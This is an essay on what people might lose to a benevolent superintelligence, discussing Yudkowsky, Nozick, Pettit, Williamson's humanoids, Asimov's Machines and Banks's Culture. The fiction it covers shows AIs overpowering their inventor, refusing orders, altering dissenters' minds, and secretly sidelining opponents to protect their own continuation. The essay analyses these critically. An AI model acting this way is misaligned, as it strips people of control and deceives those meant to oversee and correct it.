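# Benevolent superintelligence and the loss of human agency and mattering

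## What could be lost when a kind machine solves every problem

A superintelligence is an AI that does far better than the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Most discussion of such machines concerns the harm they might do, but a smaller body of philosophy, fiction and psychology bears on what people might lose to one that helped them. Similarly, a loving father who does his daughter's maths homework every evening gets her good marks but leaves her unable to add fractions. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that a child with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund still has things to do, but may not have strong enough reasons to do them. He adds that not every child who gets too much help is stunted by it.

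A benevolent superintelligence could do with every part of life what the father did with the homework. It would cure diseases, run the economy, settle quarrels and answer any question better than the person asking could. Benevolent here means that it aims at people's good and succeeds. The worry is that people would lose control over their own lives, have nothing real to win or lose, and no longer feel that anyone needs them, even though nobody had robbed, deceived or hurt them. Human help rarely goes this far. Yudkowsky argues in *Free to Optimize* that a human helper cannot foresee and arrange every part of another person's future, so some of it is left for that person to shape. A far more intelligent helper might leave people no part of their future to shape.

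### Four losses

Words like "meaning" and "purpose" tend to cover several complaints. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) looks for meaning and purpose in an identity that no longer depends on paid work. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes a fear of losing one's reasons to strive, which goes beyond a fear of unemployment. It seems better to treat four losses separately, since a person can suffer any one of them largely without the others.

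Agency is a person's power to steer what happens in their life, as distinct from the feeling of having that power. An army medic under orders has given up most of her agency, because officers decide where she sleeps, when she moves and whom she treats first. Yet whether she gets home may depend on her own skill, and the wounded need her badly.

People can hand over tasks without losing their agency. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents a population's agency as a number between 0 and 1, intended as shorthand rather than a measurement. The number is low when people can no longer shape the objectives that matter, challenge decisions or revise the arrangements. It isn't low merely because they have stopped supervising every action or understanding every component. The paper separates this number from the probability that the loss is permanent, which is useful because people can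 lose all agency and then regain it, as a patient does after three hours under anaesthetic.

Stakes are what a person stands to gain or lose by their own success or failure. Suppose the heir to that trust fund runs a rural clinic. He chose the work, he can leave it, and his patients would be worse off without him, but his own comfort will be the same whether the clinic thrives or closes. The example is imperfect because his patients still have a stake in his success. How much stakes contribute to a good life is a separate question. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* says that neither leisure nor economic necessity guarantees a meaningful life. Many people with a lot to lose have led wretched lives.

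Being needed means that someone else would be worse off without what you do for them. A woman with no dependants who sails alone across an ocean for her own reasons has plenty of agency, and her life is at stake, but nobody needs her to make the voyage.

Significance is how much a person or a species counts relative to everything else of value. If astronomers discovered a civilisation wiser than ours and millions of years older, with no interest in Earth, a nurse would go to work the next morning with the same choices, risks and patients, but humanity would look like a smaller part of what is valuable in the universe. An AI on Earth could have the same effect. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of the legal status of superintelligent systems, refers to the erosion of human exceptionalism and raises the concern that moral and legal orders based on human uniqueness would need reinterpreting.

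Being needed and being significant are both part of what philosophers and psychologists call mattering, which means counting for something to others or in the world. Psychologists also use the word for the feeling that one matters, which can differ from whether one actually does. For example, a carer may feel useless to someone who could not manage a day without her.

The four losses are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A machine could restore some stakes by organising contests with prizes, but the winners would be no more needed than before. It could return people's agency by leaving decisions to them, but it would still be just as capable, and any significance people lose because it exists would stay lost. Perhaps the machine would reduce people's significance only if it were conscious or valuable in its own right in some other way. If so, that loss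 depends largely on what kind of thing the machine is, rather than on how much it helps.

### What the worry is not

The worry about kind machines assumes that there has been no hostile takeover, in which an AI seizes power against people's will, and no badly specified goal, which leads an AI to pursue what its makers wrote down instead of what they meant.

Even under this assumption, protecting people's agency and solving their problems can conflict. If it matters to someone that she finds the proof, repairs the marriage or builds the house herself, the machine cannot do these things for her and also leave them for her to do. One might object that if agency is part of people's good, a machine that really aimed at their good would protect it, and one that failed to would be badly specified. There is some truth in this, but a correct specification would have to settle whether to sacrifice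 agency or the solution, and how often, and nobody has yet written one.

The worry about losing agency is different from a worry about boredom. Boredom is a feeling, and a sufficiently capable machine could presumably treat it with better entertainment or drugs. But a person could be absorbed from morning to night and still have no influence over her life.

In a related argument, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states. It argues that these institutions have served people largely because they depended on people's labour and thought, and that they may stop doing so once AI supplies both. Under a benevolent superintelligence they would continue to serve people, and the question is what people would lose even so.

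Some readers will think it a luxury to worry about what a kind machine might take from us. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* gives priority to more immediate dangers, such as people using AI to concentrate power, manipulate others or evade responsibility. That may well be the right order of work for this decade, but it leaves open what we should want from the machines if those dangers pass.

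### Fun theory

Yudkowsky took up that question in a series of blog posts that he began in December 2008 and condensed the following month into *31 Laws of Fun* (2009). He called the subject fun theory, an inquiry into what would make life worth living once suffering and scarcity are gone. He wrote partly in response to George Orwell and other critics, who had complained that authors could not imagine a utopia in which anyone would want to live. Yudkowsky thought that people who cannot picture a good future may not work for one. He was also responding to opponents of longer lifespans, who treated the prospect of endless boredom as a decisive argument. Finally, he wanted to show that a good life has many separate ingredients, so an AI with carelessly chosen goals would probably produce a world without value.

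*31 Laws of Fun*, which offers advice to novelists and futurists, starts by imagining an ordinary day in the life of someone who has been in utopia for a while. An exhausted peasant would be delighted to hear that he will never have to work again, but two months later the news has worn off and he still has to fill his day. Making a video game easier does not always make it better, so a good future would replace drudgery with worthwhile challenges instead of abolishing effort. Lives should have long-term consequences and not be just a series of splendid episodes. People should plan their own futures, and vastly superior minds should stay out of human pursuits, since most people dislike being overshadowed.

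The most relevant of these principles to kind machines is living by one's own strength. In *Living By Your Own Strength* (2008), Yudkowsky contrasted modern people, who depend on tools they neither understand nor could make, with hunter-gatherers, who strung their own bows, wove their own baskets and whittled their own flutes. He granted that specialisation keeps present civilisation alive, but said that a society with power to spare could treat life as a way of acquiring new strengths. He later described living by one's own strength more generally as steering one's own future, imperfectly, towards what one prefers, while understanding some of how one's actions lead to their results.

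Readers who discussed a summary of the earlier post raised some fair objections. Our ancestors also divided their labour, among men, women, children and slaves, so it is doubtful that they lived by their own strength. Some people enjoy neither discovering things nor reading about them. The readers also asked whether anyone, given the choice, would rather make all their own tools than buy good ones and get on with what they care about.

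The last of these seems to me decisive against a literal reading, on which self-reliance means craft.

It weakens the later version much less. Someone who buys a hammer still decides what to build and sees the results of her own work, whereas a machine that chose the house, built it and furnished it to her taste would leave her nothing to decide. The evidence for either version is thin, though. Yudkowsky's test is whether readers agree, on reflection, that they would want this for themselves and others, and readers of a blog about rationality are not representative of humanity.

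### Feeling that one steers, and steering

The philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment in *The Experience Machine* (1974) is the standard reason for thinking that it would not be enough for a superintelligence to give people only the feeling of control. Neuropsychologists offer to float you in a tank with electrodes on your brain, where you will feel as if you are writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two. While you are in the tank, you believe that the experiences are real. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

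Nozick thought that we would not, and inferred that something matters to us besides how life feels from the inside. He suggested that we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. *The Experience Machine*, a University of Notre Dame teaching page, gives an everyday example of the first, in which you solve a puzzle in a dream, feel proud, and wake to find that you have solved nothing.

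Nozick then imagined machines that would supply what the first one lacked. A transformation machine turns you into the sort of person you would like to be. A result machine produces in the world any result that you would have produced. Nozick was most disturbed by something all these machines shared, "their living of our lives for us". The result machine is the closest to a benevolent superintelligence. The novel exists and the friend's illness really has gone, but the person had no part in bringing either about. Such a machine could therefore take away what Nozick cared about without deceiving anyone.

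A subtler machine might let people keep the feeling of choice. Suppose a man's AI assistant shows him three flats, arranged so that he will take the second. He compares them and signs for it. He did choose, in a sense, but if he had leaned another way, the assistant would have changed the list so that he still took the same flat. Yudkowsky's objection in *Free to Optimize* applies here: "I want to really steer my own life, not just believe that I do".

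The thought experiment relies on readers' reactions, so it gives someone who would happily plug in no reason to change their mind. It also shows at most that experience is not the only thing that matters. Later, in 1989, Nozick allowed that limited doses of the machine might be quite acceptable, and that happiness might even be the most important of the things that matter. Neither the thought experiment nor this later discussion establishes how much comfort, or how many cures, a person should give up to do more for herself.

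### Paternalism

In the same discussion, Nozick held that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it. Yudkowsky instead bases his case on what people prefer. If only preference counts, a kind machine can ask people how much help they want and act on the answer. But if agency is good for people whether or not they want it, the machine might conclude that someone who gladly lets it run her life is making a mistake, and refuse to do so.

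That refusal would be paternalism, which means interfering with people, or withholding something from them, without their consent and for their own good. A chemist who refuses to sell a drug because the price is about to rise is not being paternalistic, because he isn't acting for the customer's good. Nor is a friend who withholds a crossword answer at your request, because you consented.

An exchange in the comments under Yudkowsky's *Eutopia is Scary* (2009) shows how small the difference may be between an acceptable limit on help and an objectionable one. It concerned a hypothetical walkthrough for the rest of your life, like a video game guide, to be used only when stuck. One reader replied that he would use it to sort out his job and his finances, read some vague general advice, and then lock it in a safe deposit box. He might also search it for a cure for cancer, since he thought some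 things were worth a little cheating. He chose these limits himself. If an AI had locked the guide in the same box without asking him, he would have had reason to object.

Leaving every choice to the person is not a complete answer because, according to *31 Laws of Fun*, being offered a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to someone who always refuses the offer. Yet Yudkowsky also thought it may be too much interference to stop people who have grown strong enough to hurt themselves without outside help. He wanted more dangerous options to be harder to unlock, but someone would still have to decide how hard.

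No one has lived under a superintelligence, so the evidence has to come from imagined worlds and from people in partly similar situations. Jack Williamson imagined humanoids, robots whose care people may not refuse, and Iain M. Banks imagined the Culture, a society of plenty under superior machines. Nick Bostrom describes a "solved world", which he calls post-instrumental because no practical purpose requires human effort. Novelists and philosophers can take away everything at once, but they also decide how their characters feel about it. Groups of real people can be measured, though each has lost only part of what is at issue. Go players and mathematicians work beside better minds, nursing home residents often have nobody who depends on them, and lottery winners and retirees no longer have to earn a living. There are also proposals for machines that deliberately limit their help. These range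 from Yudkowsky's suggestion of improving the world's rules and otherwise leaving people alone to tutoring programs that will not give a pupil the answer.

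## Williamson's humanoids: care that people may not refuse

In Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands*, published in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, Underhill sells clumsy household robots in a small town. One afternoon he finds that a rival has opened a showroom there for humanoids, small, black, graceful robots directed by a single brain on a distant planet. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". A humanoid visits Underhill's office and asks him to sign over his property in exchange for their service. Underhill says he would rather run his own business and look after himself. The humanoid tells him that the directive makes this impossible, because people no longer need to look after themselves.

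Underhill's wife, Aurora, accepts a free trial of a humanoid. On its first day it cleans the house, cooks, teaches their daughter music and does Aurora's hair, and she is delighted. Underhill orders it out, but it says it can leave only if Aurora asks. Some time later he finds her in tears, asking whether they can ever get rid of the humanoids. The one beside them says that its function is to serve all men forever.

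### How the prohibitions follow from the directive

The humanoids start by taking over the driving, which they call too dangerous for human beings. Underhill has just driven through a red light. They fit the house with doors that only they can open, because their service includes every task, even opening a door. Underhill can't work his bath taps or windows, since someone might drown or jump. Aurora loses her kitchen because stoves are hot and knives are sharp, and then her sewing needles. Their son loses his football and his skates. When Underhill bitterly suggests a set of wooden blocks, the humanoids tell him that wood is dangerously hard and has splinters. They take away Aurora's novels because the books deal with unhappy people in dangerous situations, and her sweets because the slightest excess weight shortens life.

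Most of these reasons are true as far as they go. Knives, for example, can cut people. The humanoids also haven't malfunctioned, unlike the machine in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", which breaks down. The directive requires them to prevent harm without specifying how small a harm is worth preventing, and it gives no weight to what a person might gain by taking a risk. They therefore have a reason to remove anything that carries any risk. A human safety officer with the same instructions would stop at some point, if only because he ran out of money or felt ridiculous, but the humanoids have unlimited labour and don't feel embarrassment.

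Although their directive includes the word "obey", the humanoids disobey any order that conflicts with protecting people. Their inventor, an old man called Sledge who lodges above Underhill's garage, had exempted himself, so that no humanoid could touch him, come into a place where he was or interfere with his freedom unless he asked. When he toured the planet where he had built them, he found that they had forbidden science, because laboratories can produce dangerous things, and had put every means of suicide out of reach. He went back to the great brain to rewrite the directive, and the humanoids overpowered him. They explain later that his exemption is subordinate to the directive.

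The humanoids also treat unhappiness as a harm. They have cured many people of it with brain surgery, drugs and hypnosis, among them a man who crossed a range of volcanic mountains to shoot Sledge. The man woke from the operation with a silly grin and no memory of why he had come. With Underhill's help, Sledge builds a weapon on his kitchen table to destroy the brain that controls the humanoids. They let him finish it because they can use its power source, and then disable it. Sledge collapses, gives up his exemption and has surgery. The next day he is cheerful and thinks the humanoids are wonderful. A humanoid says that he had a tumour, which made him imagine that he had invented them. On the way home, Underhill assures his humanoid driver that he is perfectly happy and won't need an operation.

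Williamson returned to the humanoids in a novel, *The Humanoids* (1949), which Kirkus Reviews finds more hopeful than the earlier story. The novel's rebel eventually accepts the humanoids, but only after a machine has altered his mind. His approval is therefore poor evidence that they deserve it, and he cannot check whether they do.

I think the fault here lies in a badly written instruction and has little to do with kindness. Sledge says he never meant the directive to apply so thoroughly, and the humanoids are not benevolent by the definition used here, because they do not succeed in doing people good. But it matters how one would repair them. A better directive might weigh Aurora's pleasure in sewing against the occasional pricked finger and give her back her needles, but she would have them only as long as the humanoids judged that sewing was good for her. Sledge wanted a different change,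 which would have left people free to risk their lives if they pleased and take the consequences. Under his version, Aurora could keep her needles even if the humanoids were right that she would be better off without them.

### Steering that nobody notices

In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, Stoddard treats Williamson's novelette as an example of how science fiction writers comment on one another's stories. Isaac Asimov is an obvious writer to read alongside Williamson. From 1942, his robots could not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm, and they had to obey orders that did not conflict with this rule. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Asimov imagined how machines built on similar principles might run a whole economy.

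The story takes place in 2052, when four great Machines manage the world's four regions. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, is worried about small errors. A steelworks has produced too much, a canal is behind schedule, and a few people have lost their positions. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, works out that the Machines are making these errors on purpose. The people who suffer belong to a movement that opposes the Machines. The Machines treat their own survival as necessary to humanity's good, so they push their opponents aside as gently as they can. If a manager habitually ignores a Machine's advice, the Machine allows for that in its next advice. The Machines keep all this secret because knowing it would hurt people.

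An ordinary day under Asimov's Machines is much better than one under the humanoids. People keep their skates and sweets, and most keep their jobs. The Machines also hide their interference better, but these benefits come from their interfering less. If the humanoids wanted Aurora to stop sewing and secretly arranged for every shop in town to run out of needles, instead of confiscating hers, she would sew no more than if they had taken them. She would be spared a humiliation, but she would blame the shops, or drift into another hobby and think she had lost interest in sewing. When the humanoids take her needles openly, she at least knows whom to be angry with, and she can look for other people who are angry too.

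Hidden steering, then, seems to me worse than open prohibition for the same amount of interference. Someone who cares only about how life feels will disagree, since hidden steering hurts less. The humanoids use both, as Sledge's imaginary tumour shows.

Calvin defends the Machines by arguing that humanity never controlled its own future, because economic forces, the climate and the fortunes of war always decided it. She is partly right. A farmer ruined by drought in the 1930s had no more say in the matter than a manager pushed aside by a Machine. But a drought did not change in response to the farmer digging a well, whereas the Machines predict when a manager will ignore them and adjust for it. Like the man choosing a flat from his AI assistant's list, the manager makes real choices, but the outcome no longer depends on them.

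### The kind master

Suppose instead that a superintelligence forbids nothing and steers nobody, though it could take over people's lives at any time. On a common view of freedom, these people would be entirely free, because nobody is stopping them from doing anything.

The philosopher Philip Pettit has long argued against that view. His theory is called republican after the Roman republic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as part of a revival that treats domination as the primary political evil. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) goes back to the Latin word *dominatio*, which the Romans used for a slave's dependence on a master's will. Suppose a slave has a kind master who lets him go where he wants, marry whom he wants and keep what he earns, and nobody interferes with him for years. Pettit considers him unfree the whole time, because he does all these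 things by permission that the master could withdraw at any moment.

In Pettit's 1997 definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge them. Citizens can therefore be taxed and remain free if they control the government that levies the tax. A slave is unfree even if his master never interferes with him. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the theory to present-day algorithms and the companies behind them, quotes Pettit's remark that freedom requires not just open doors but also "no doorkeeper who can close a door". The humanoids are doorkeepers of this kind, since Underhill has to wait for one to let him out of his own house.

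Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this theory to superintelligence. He starts from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He argues that a machine that interfered only for our good would be a benevolent dictator. One that consulted us first would be better, but consent protects people only if they can enforce a refusal. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but they could not overthrow a superintelligence. He adds that people in this position would learn to pander, as employees do with a boss who can make trouble for them on a whim. He concludes that we should reconsider research that might produce such a machine, though he allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become its pets.

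The pandering depends on people's doubts about the machine. If they had good reason to be sure that it would never interfere, they would have less cause to flatter it or worry about it. It would still be able to interfere, but it isn't obvious how bad that is. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that every step of Sparrow's argument applies equally to a perfectly good God, whom nobody could control or overthrow either. Anyone persuaded by Sparrow should therefore hope that God does not exist. They should also hope that there is no wise and kind alien civilisation with the technology to reach us, which Luck thinks would be a suspect thing to hope for.

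Some readers will accept both conclusions, so the comparison alone doesn't refute them. Luck's positive case is more interesting. He imagines that humanity grows decadent on technologies its AI helped create, becomes afraid of losing its luxuries, and decides to strike first at any alien civilisation that has, or is close to having, a superintelligence. An AI that could never act against our interests would have to let this happen, whereas one that could dominate us might stop it. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while someone is still able to step in for the right reasons.

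I find the example convincing, but the AI in it steps in to protect others, as the police do, so the example doesn't justify a power to take away Aurora's sweets for the sake of her own health. Luck also cites the case of parents, who dominate their children and probably should, though he grants that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are. The attack example still leaves republicans with a difficulty. If people could have switched off the AI, they would presumably have done so before attacking, so it could protect the intended victims only because people could not control it.

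### Rules, and machines without a will

Republicans hold that great power can be compatible with freedom if it is bound by rules. Luck cites a definition on which power is arbitrary unless effective rules or procedures reliably give the people under it control over its use. By that standard, a superintelligence might be no more of a master than a well-run court if people could inspect its decisions, overrule them and rewrite its instructions.

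Making such a rule effective is difficult. Sledge had one, and it failed when he needed it. Sparrow notes that writers on superintelligence generally expect such a machine to be able to outwit human attempts to limit its power. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rost tests superintelligent authority against six conditions, including non-domination, and finds structural failures in four. People can hardly hold a ruler to account if they cannot follow its reasons. Binding rules may still be possible, but anyone who relies on them has to explain how they would constrain a ruler cleverer than everyone who enforces them.

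Another reply is that a machine might have no arbitrary will for people to be subject to. A slave is at the mercy of a human master's moods, but the humanoids have no moods. Sledge built them to be incapable of choosing evil, and every one of them would always treat Underhill the same way. Sparrow accepts that a machine would preserve our freedom if its design meant it could not want to act against us. He wonders whether such a machine would still count as an agent, and doubts that we could build such limits into a superintelligence. Luck replies that a decent person is incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and is still fully an agent.

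Williamson's story counts against relying on a fixed will, even a well-intentioned one. Nobody can correct the humanoids because they never waver. Sparrow sees the same danger, since a machine's fixed idea of our interests may diverge from our own. The humanoids dominate everyone, including the man who wrote their directive, if "arbitrary" power means power beyond the control of the people affected, but they dominate no one if it means capricious power. The first meaning seems more useful, because Underhill would be no better off if he learned that the humanoids were not capricious.

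However, if the mere capacity to interfere were enough to make people unfree, nobody would ever have been free. A large enough group of your fellow citizens could take your house tomorrow, and no constitution makes this strictly impossible. The sensible response is to treat domination as a matter of degree, as Pettit does, and to ask how difficult or risky it would be for the powerful party to interfere. Citizens who wanted your house would have to organise, break the law and face resistance. For a superintelligence, interfering might involve no effort or risk. This would be an extreme form of a vulnerability that people already live with, and we cannot work out from the theory of domination how many cures or how much comfort would make up for it.

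### If people could send the humanoids away

If every house in Two Rivers had a button that sent the humanoids away for good, and the great brain could not disable it, most of what is horrible in the story would disappear. Aurora would get back her needles and Sledge would keep his memory. The case against care that people cannot refuse is strong even if the care is better judged, because Aurora would still have to ask permission to sew.

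A few losses would remain even if people had the button. Underhill's daughter, who had dreamed of being a great musician, gives up the violin because she realises that she will never be as good as the humanoids, however hard she tries. They have not forbidden it, and they teach her very well. Underhill's business would probably still fail. A customer returns a robot she bought the week before, admitting that it does everything the guarantee promised, but she has now seen a humanoid. One of his salesmen resigns because he has a humanoid at home and no longer needs to work. With the button, Underhill could send away his own humanoids, but not his customers'. These may be real harms, or only what happens whenever something better comes along. We cannot tell which from Williamson's story, because nobody in Two Rivers has the button.

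## The Culture: freedom and plenty under superior machines

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks gave his characters something close to such a button. He set a series of novels in and around the Culture, a civilisation of thirty trillion people, most of whom live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the starships and most of what happens on the Orbitals, but people may refuse their help or leave for another civilisation. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) lists Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman among those who say they like Banks's work.

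In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) describes a society where machines too simple to be conscious run the factories and human labour is indistinguishable from a hobby. People can switch off pain and release drugs from glands in their heads. They usually live for 350 to 400 years, though some choose to live forever.

The Culture has no laws. Hosts stop inviting people who behave badly, and strangers write sarcastic articles about them. A murderer is offered treatment and given a slap-drone, a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again. People who long to rule others mostly end up playing very complicated games. Someone who would rather be emperor of a backward planet can fly there in his own ship, but Contact, the branch of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, will follow him and prevent him from doing harm. People may also renounce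 the Culture altogether, but they then lose access to its technology.

It is less clear how much say people have in running the Culture. Any citizen can propose a referendum, and everyone the result might affect, human or machine, has one vote. A machine then usually carries out the decision, while humans take turns as liaison officers. Banks describes the levers of power as "extremely widely distributed, and very short". Humans are unnecessary on starships, where he puts their status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", and the most arrogant ships only pretend to listen to them.

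The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* interprets all this as liberalism on the largest possible scale, in worlds that the Minds govern. *The Culture novels as a dystopia*, a deliberately hostile reading, goes further and argues that humans there are pets with no real influence. Banks's essay offers some evidence against that view, since ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight a great war, and those that voted against it declared themselves neutral. Still, a Mind could presumably out-argue any human before the vote. People in the Culture have a great deal of agency in their private lives but perhaps very little beyond them.

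### The urge not to feel useless

*Consider Phlebas* (1987), the first Culture novel, says that the Culture can satisfy every desire from within itself except "the urge not to feel useless", which its people and machines share. It deals with this urge through good works abroad. Its Contact section looks for less advanced civilisations and sometimes interferes in their history, openly or in secret, to improve it. According to the novel, these good works are the only justification for the easy life everyone else leads.

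In the essay, Banks says that people would find a life of mere enjoyment slightly empty, so they need Contact to make them feel "vicariously useful". Contact is a small part of the Culture, and the average citizen rarely meets one of its ships. Most people are therefore like a Norwegian who is proud of her country's foreign aid. Her pride may be reasonable, but the patients it helps in Malawi would be no worse off if she had done nothing.

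The essay also mentions that people can be useful within the Culture, because some manufacturing and maintenance needs intelligent supervision. The Culture can adjust the amount of supervision to suit how many people want to do it, which makes it partly an artificial purpose, a goal set up so that someone has something to strive for. Suppose a man feels useful watching over a shipyard for six hours a week, then learns that it could have run without him and that the local machine created the post because he had seemed low. He might well go on enjoying the work, as people enjoy crosswords, but he could no longer believe that the ships depended on it.

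### The main-character argument

Yudkowsky regards the Culture as the utopia to beat. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), one of his posts on fun theory, he argues that its main problem is the Minds. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People in the Culture have little to overcome. Their games can be fiendishly hard, but the results have no lasting consequences for their lives.
2. When people want something, they ask a Mind, which supplies it. They have little use for becoming stronger or cleverer.
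3. The Minds are so much more capable that they take over the role of main character in the story of the civilisation.
4. People need to be needed, and the Minds do not need them.
5. Good works abroad cannot justify people's lives, because a Mind would do the same work better and faster.
6. Beings with ordinary human emotions should therefore not have to share a playing field with superintelligences.

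Yudkowsky explains the role of main character by comparing the Culture with Narnia. In C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, four children join a war against the White Witch, and the lion Aslan defeats her. Aslan had gathered his army before the children arrived and could have led it without them, so Yudkowsky thinks that they play no real part in the victory and that the plot would make more sense without the lion. This is a little unfair to Lewis, since Edmund, one of the children, smashes the Witch's wand when his side is losing. But Edmund's act matters only because Aslan is elsewhere, which rather supports Yudkowsky's point.

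Yudkowsky says his objection to the Culture would still apply if Banks's Minds were forbidden to use humans as pawns, a change that an admirer of the Culture might propose. If Aslan sat on a hill throughout the war and promised to do nothing unless asked, the children could then lead the army. But everyone would know that asking him would end the fighting in a minute, and the war would become something like a dangerous sport.

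He objects to having greater minds nearby, doing the things that people would otherwise do. He believes the universe is big enough to contain vast numbers of such minds already, and this doesn't trouble him. His complaint is therefore more about agency and being needed than about significance. Some Go players and mathematicians have wondered whether the presence of a better mind lowers a person's worth, and his complaint leaves that question open.

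### Do the Minds really need nobody?

Studies of nursing homes and volunteering offer some evidence about the psychological claim that people need to be needed. Readers objected more to the claim that the Minds do not need people. One commenter on the post argued that even a Mind should gain by leaving some work to humans, just as a country that is worse at making everything can still trade profitably with a better one.

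Another reader replied with an example in which a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one of either. If the human is there anyway, letting him make a widget adds to the total. But humans also use matter and energy that could go into another Mind. A Mind that divides its year equally, with a human helping, produces 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets, while two Minds produce 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. The argument from trade works only if the human uses no resources that could go into another Mind, and even then he contributes one widget in 501.

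The novels offer better candidates. A commenter points out that a handful of humans in the Culture can reliably reach the right decision, and that the Minds respect them for it, though this doesn't help the rest of the thirty trillion much. Other candidates are the human agents of Special Circumstances, Contact's secret branch. *The Culture novels as a dystopia* calls this branch a sham, because the Minds could build artificial agents that would outperform every human in the books. One reader disagrees, citing *The Player of Games*, in which the Minds send a human game-player called Gurgeh to a cruel empire. This reader thinks the Minds need a human front to manipulate the empire psychologically, and that conquering it by force would probably kill far more people.

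If that is right, Gurgeh is needed because he is human, not because he is the best player. But the Minds are steering him, and a drone keeps watch in case the alien society changes his values. He matters more than his neighbours at home but has less control over what he is doing than they do.

The argument against good works also seems hasty. A lifeguard who pulls a child out of the sea has saved the child, even if a faster swimmer was on the beach. But it would be wrong for the faster swimmer to hang back so that the lifeguard could feel useful while the child swallowed more water. The same criticism applies to the good works of the Culture's humans whenever a Mind could have done them sooner.

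Another of Yudkowsky's reasons for not basing a civilisation's worth on rescue is that it may run out of victims. If the only purpose of life were to end suffering, ending all life would achieve it. He would rather people's lives were good enough to need no outside justification. *31 Laws of Fun* suggests that people with nobody left to rescue could still care about friends and family, truth, freedom and common projects.

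### What Yudkowsky would build instead

His basic remedy is to keep people from having to act alongside vastly superior minds. It still allows for superintelligence, but he wants the first one to be nonsentient, with no subjective experience and none of the other features that would make it a person.

Yudkowsky's first reason is that creating a new kind of sentient mind cannot be undone, because the new mind could be wronged by being switched off or rewritten. A nonsentient machine leaves more options open, including making sentient ones later. A sentient superintelligence might also mean that humanity had already handed over to a successor, and he did not think he had the right to decide this for six billion other people. His last reason is that a machine that tries to predict people might simulate them in so much detail that the simulations are conscious. Preventing this would require a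 test that identifies computations that are definitely not people. He thinks it is probably easier to build a powerful machine that isn't a person than to find such a test, though he admits to being confused about the subject.

A nonsentient superintelligence could make people just as unnecessary as a Mind could, so it would also have to hold back. Suppose an enchanted sword replaced Aslan and killed the Witch by itself. No lion would upstage the children, but they would still play no real part in her defeat. *31 Laws of Fun* accordingly asks for AIs that are "neither sentient nor meddlesome".

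A nonsentient machine might also have more moral status than the proposal suggests. *On the moral patiency of non sentient beings part 1* argues that agency and values are more fundamental than consciousness, so an intelligent agent that feels nothing may still deserve moral consideration. If so, people could wrong such a machine by rewriting its goals, and building one would be less reversible than Yudkowsky hoped. Building a nonsentient machine might still be the more cautious choice, since one with feelings would presumably raise the same problem and others.

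Yudkowsky finds it odd that the Culture's citizens never seem to get cleverer, and suspects this is connected to their choosing to die after four hundred years. He proposes that people who are already alive gradually become more intelligent, at whatever rate makes for a good life, perhaps until they are Minds themselves, and decide along the way what sort of galaxy they want. New people could start out as powerful minds, or have a different emotional makeup that leaves them content to live beside much greater ones.

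He is warier of altering people who already exist. *31 Laws of Fun* warns that tampering with minds and emotions is far riskier than changing the world around them. Sledge's surgery shows why, because it made him happy with the humanoids by removing the part of him that objected. A person created without the need to be needed would have lost no such part. Some would still find it sinister to design people who do not mind being superfluous, but it is harder to identify a victim.

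### Tyrants, and people who grow too fast

One commenter argued that people need the Minds as protection from one another. Human civilisations have often collapsed because somebody wanted power or military glory, and a society as rich as the Culture would tempt such people too. Banks's description of megalomaniacs in games, and in ships that Contact follows, suggests that he had thought about this.

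Yudkowsky had anticipated a similar point, that the Culture's wealth and technology would be impossible without the Minds. He answered that the Minds must then be a necessary evil. That doesn't follow, since people also need surgeons and don't regard them as an evil. His nonsentient superintelligence is a better answer, because it could guard against tyrants without playing any other part in people's lives. A slap-drone does roughly this, following murderers and leaving everyone else alone. But a machine strong enough to stop every possible tyrant could also dominate everyone else, in Pettit's sense, and people would have to trust it not to interfere otherwise.

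A commenter called Zubon raised a difficulty with gradual growth. Among six billion people, someone will want to become a Mind immediately. Even if a machine limited everyone to the pace that was good for them, that pace would be very fast for somebody. That person would soon make everyone else's efforts superfluous, which is the problem gradual growth was meant to avoid.

Yudkowsky replied that a single power in overall control could fence off people who grew too fast, or slow down their experience of time. Suppose Anna's abilities double every ten years she experiences, and Ben's every hundred. If Anna's mind runs at a tenth of the speed of Ben's, both double their abilities every hundred calendar years, so they grow at the same rate.

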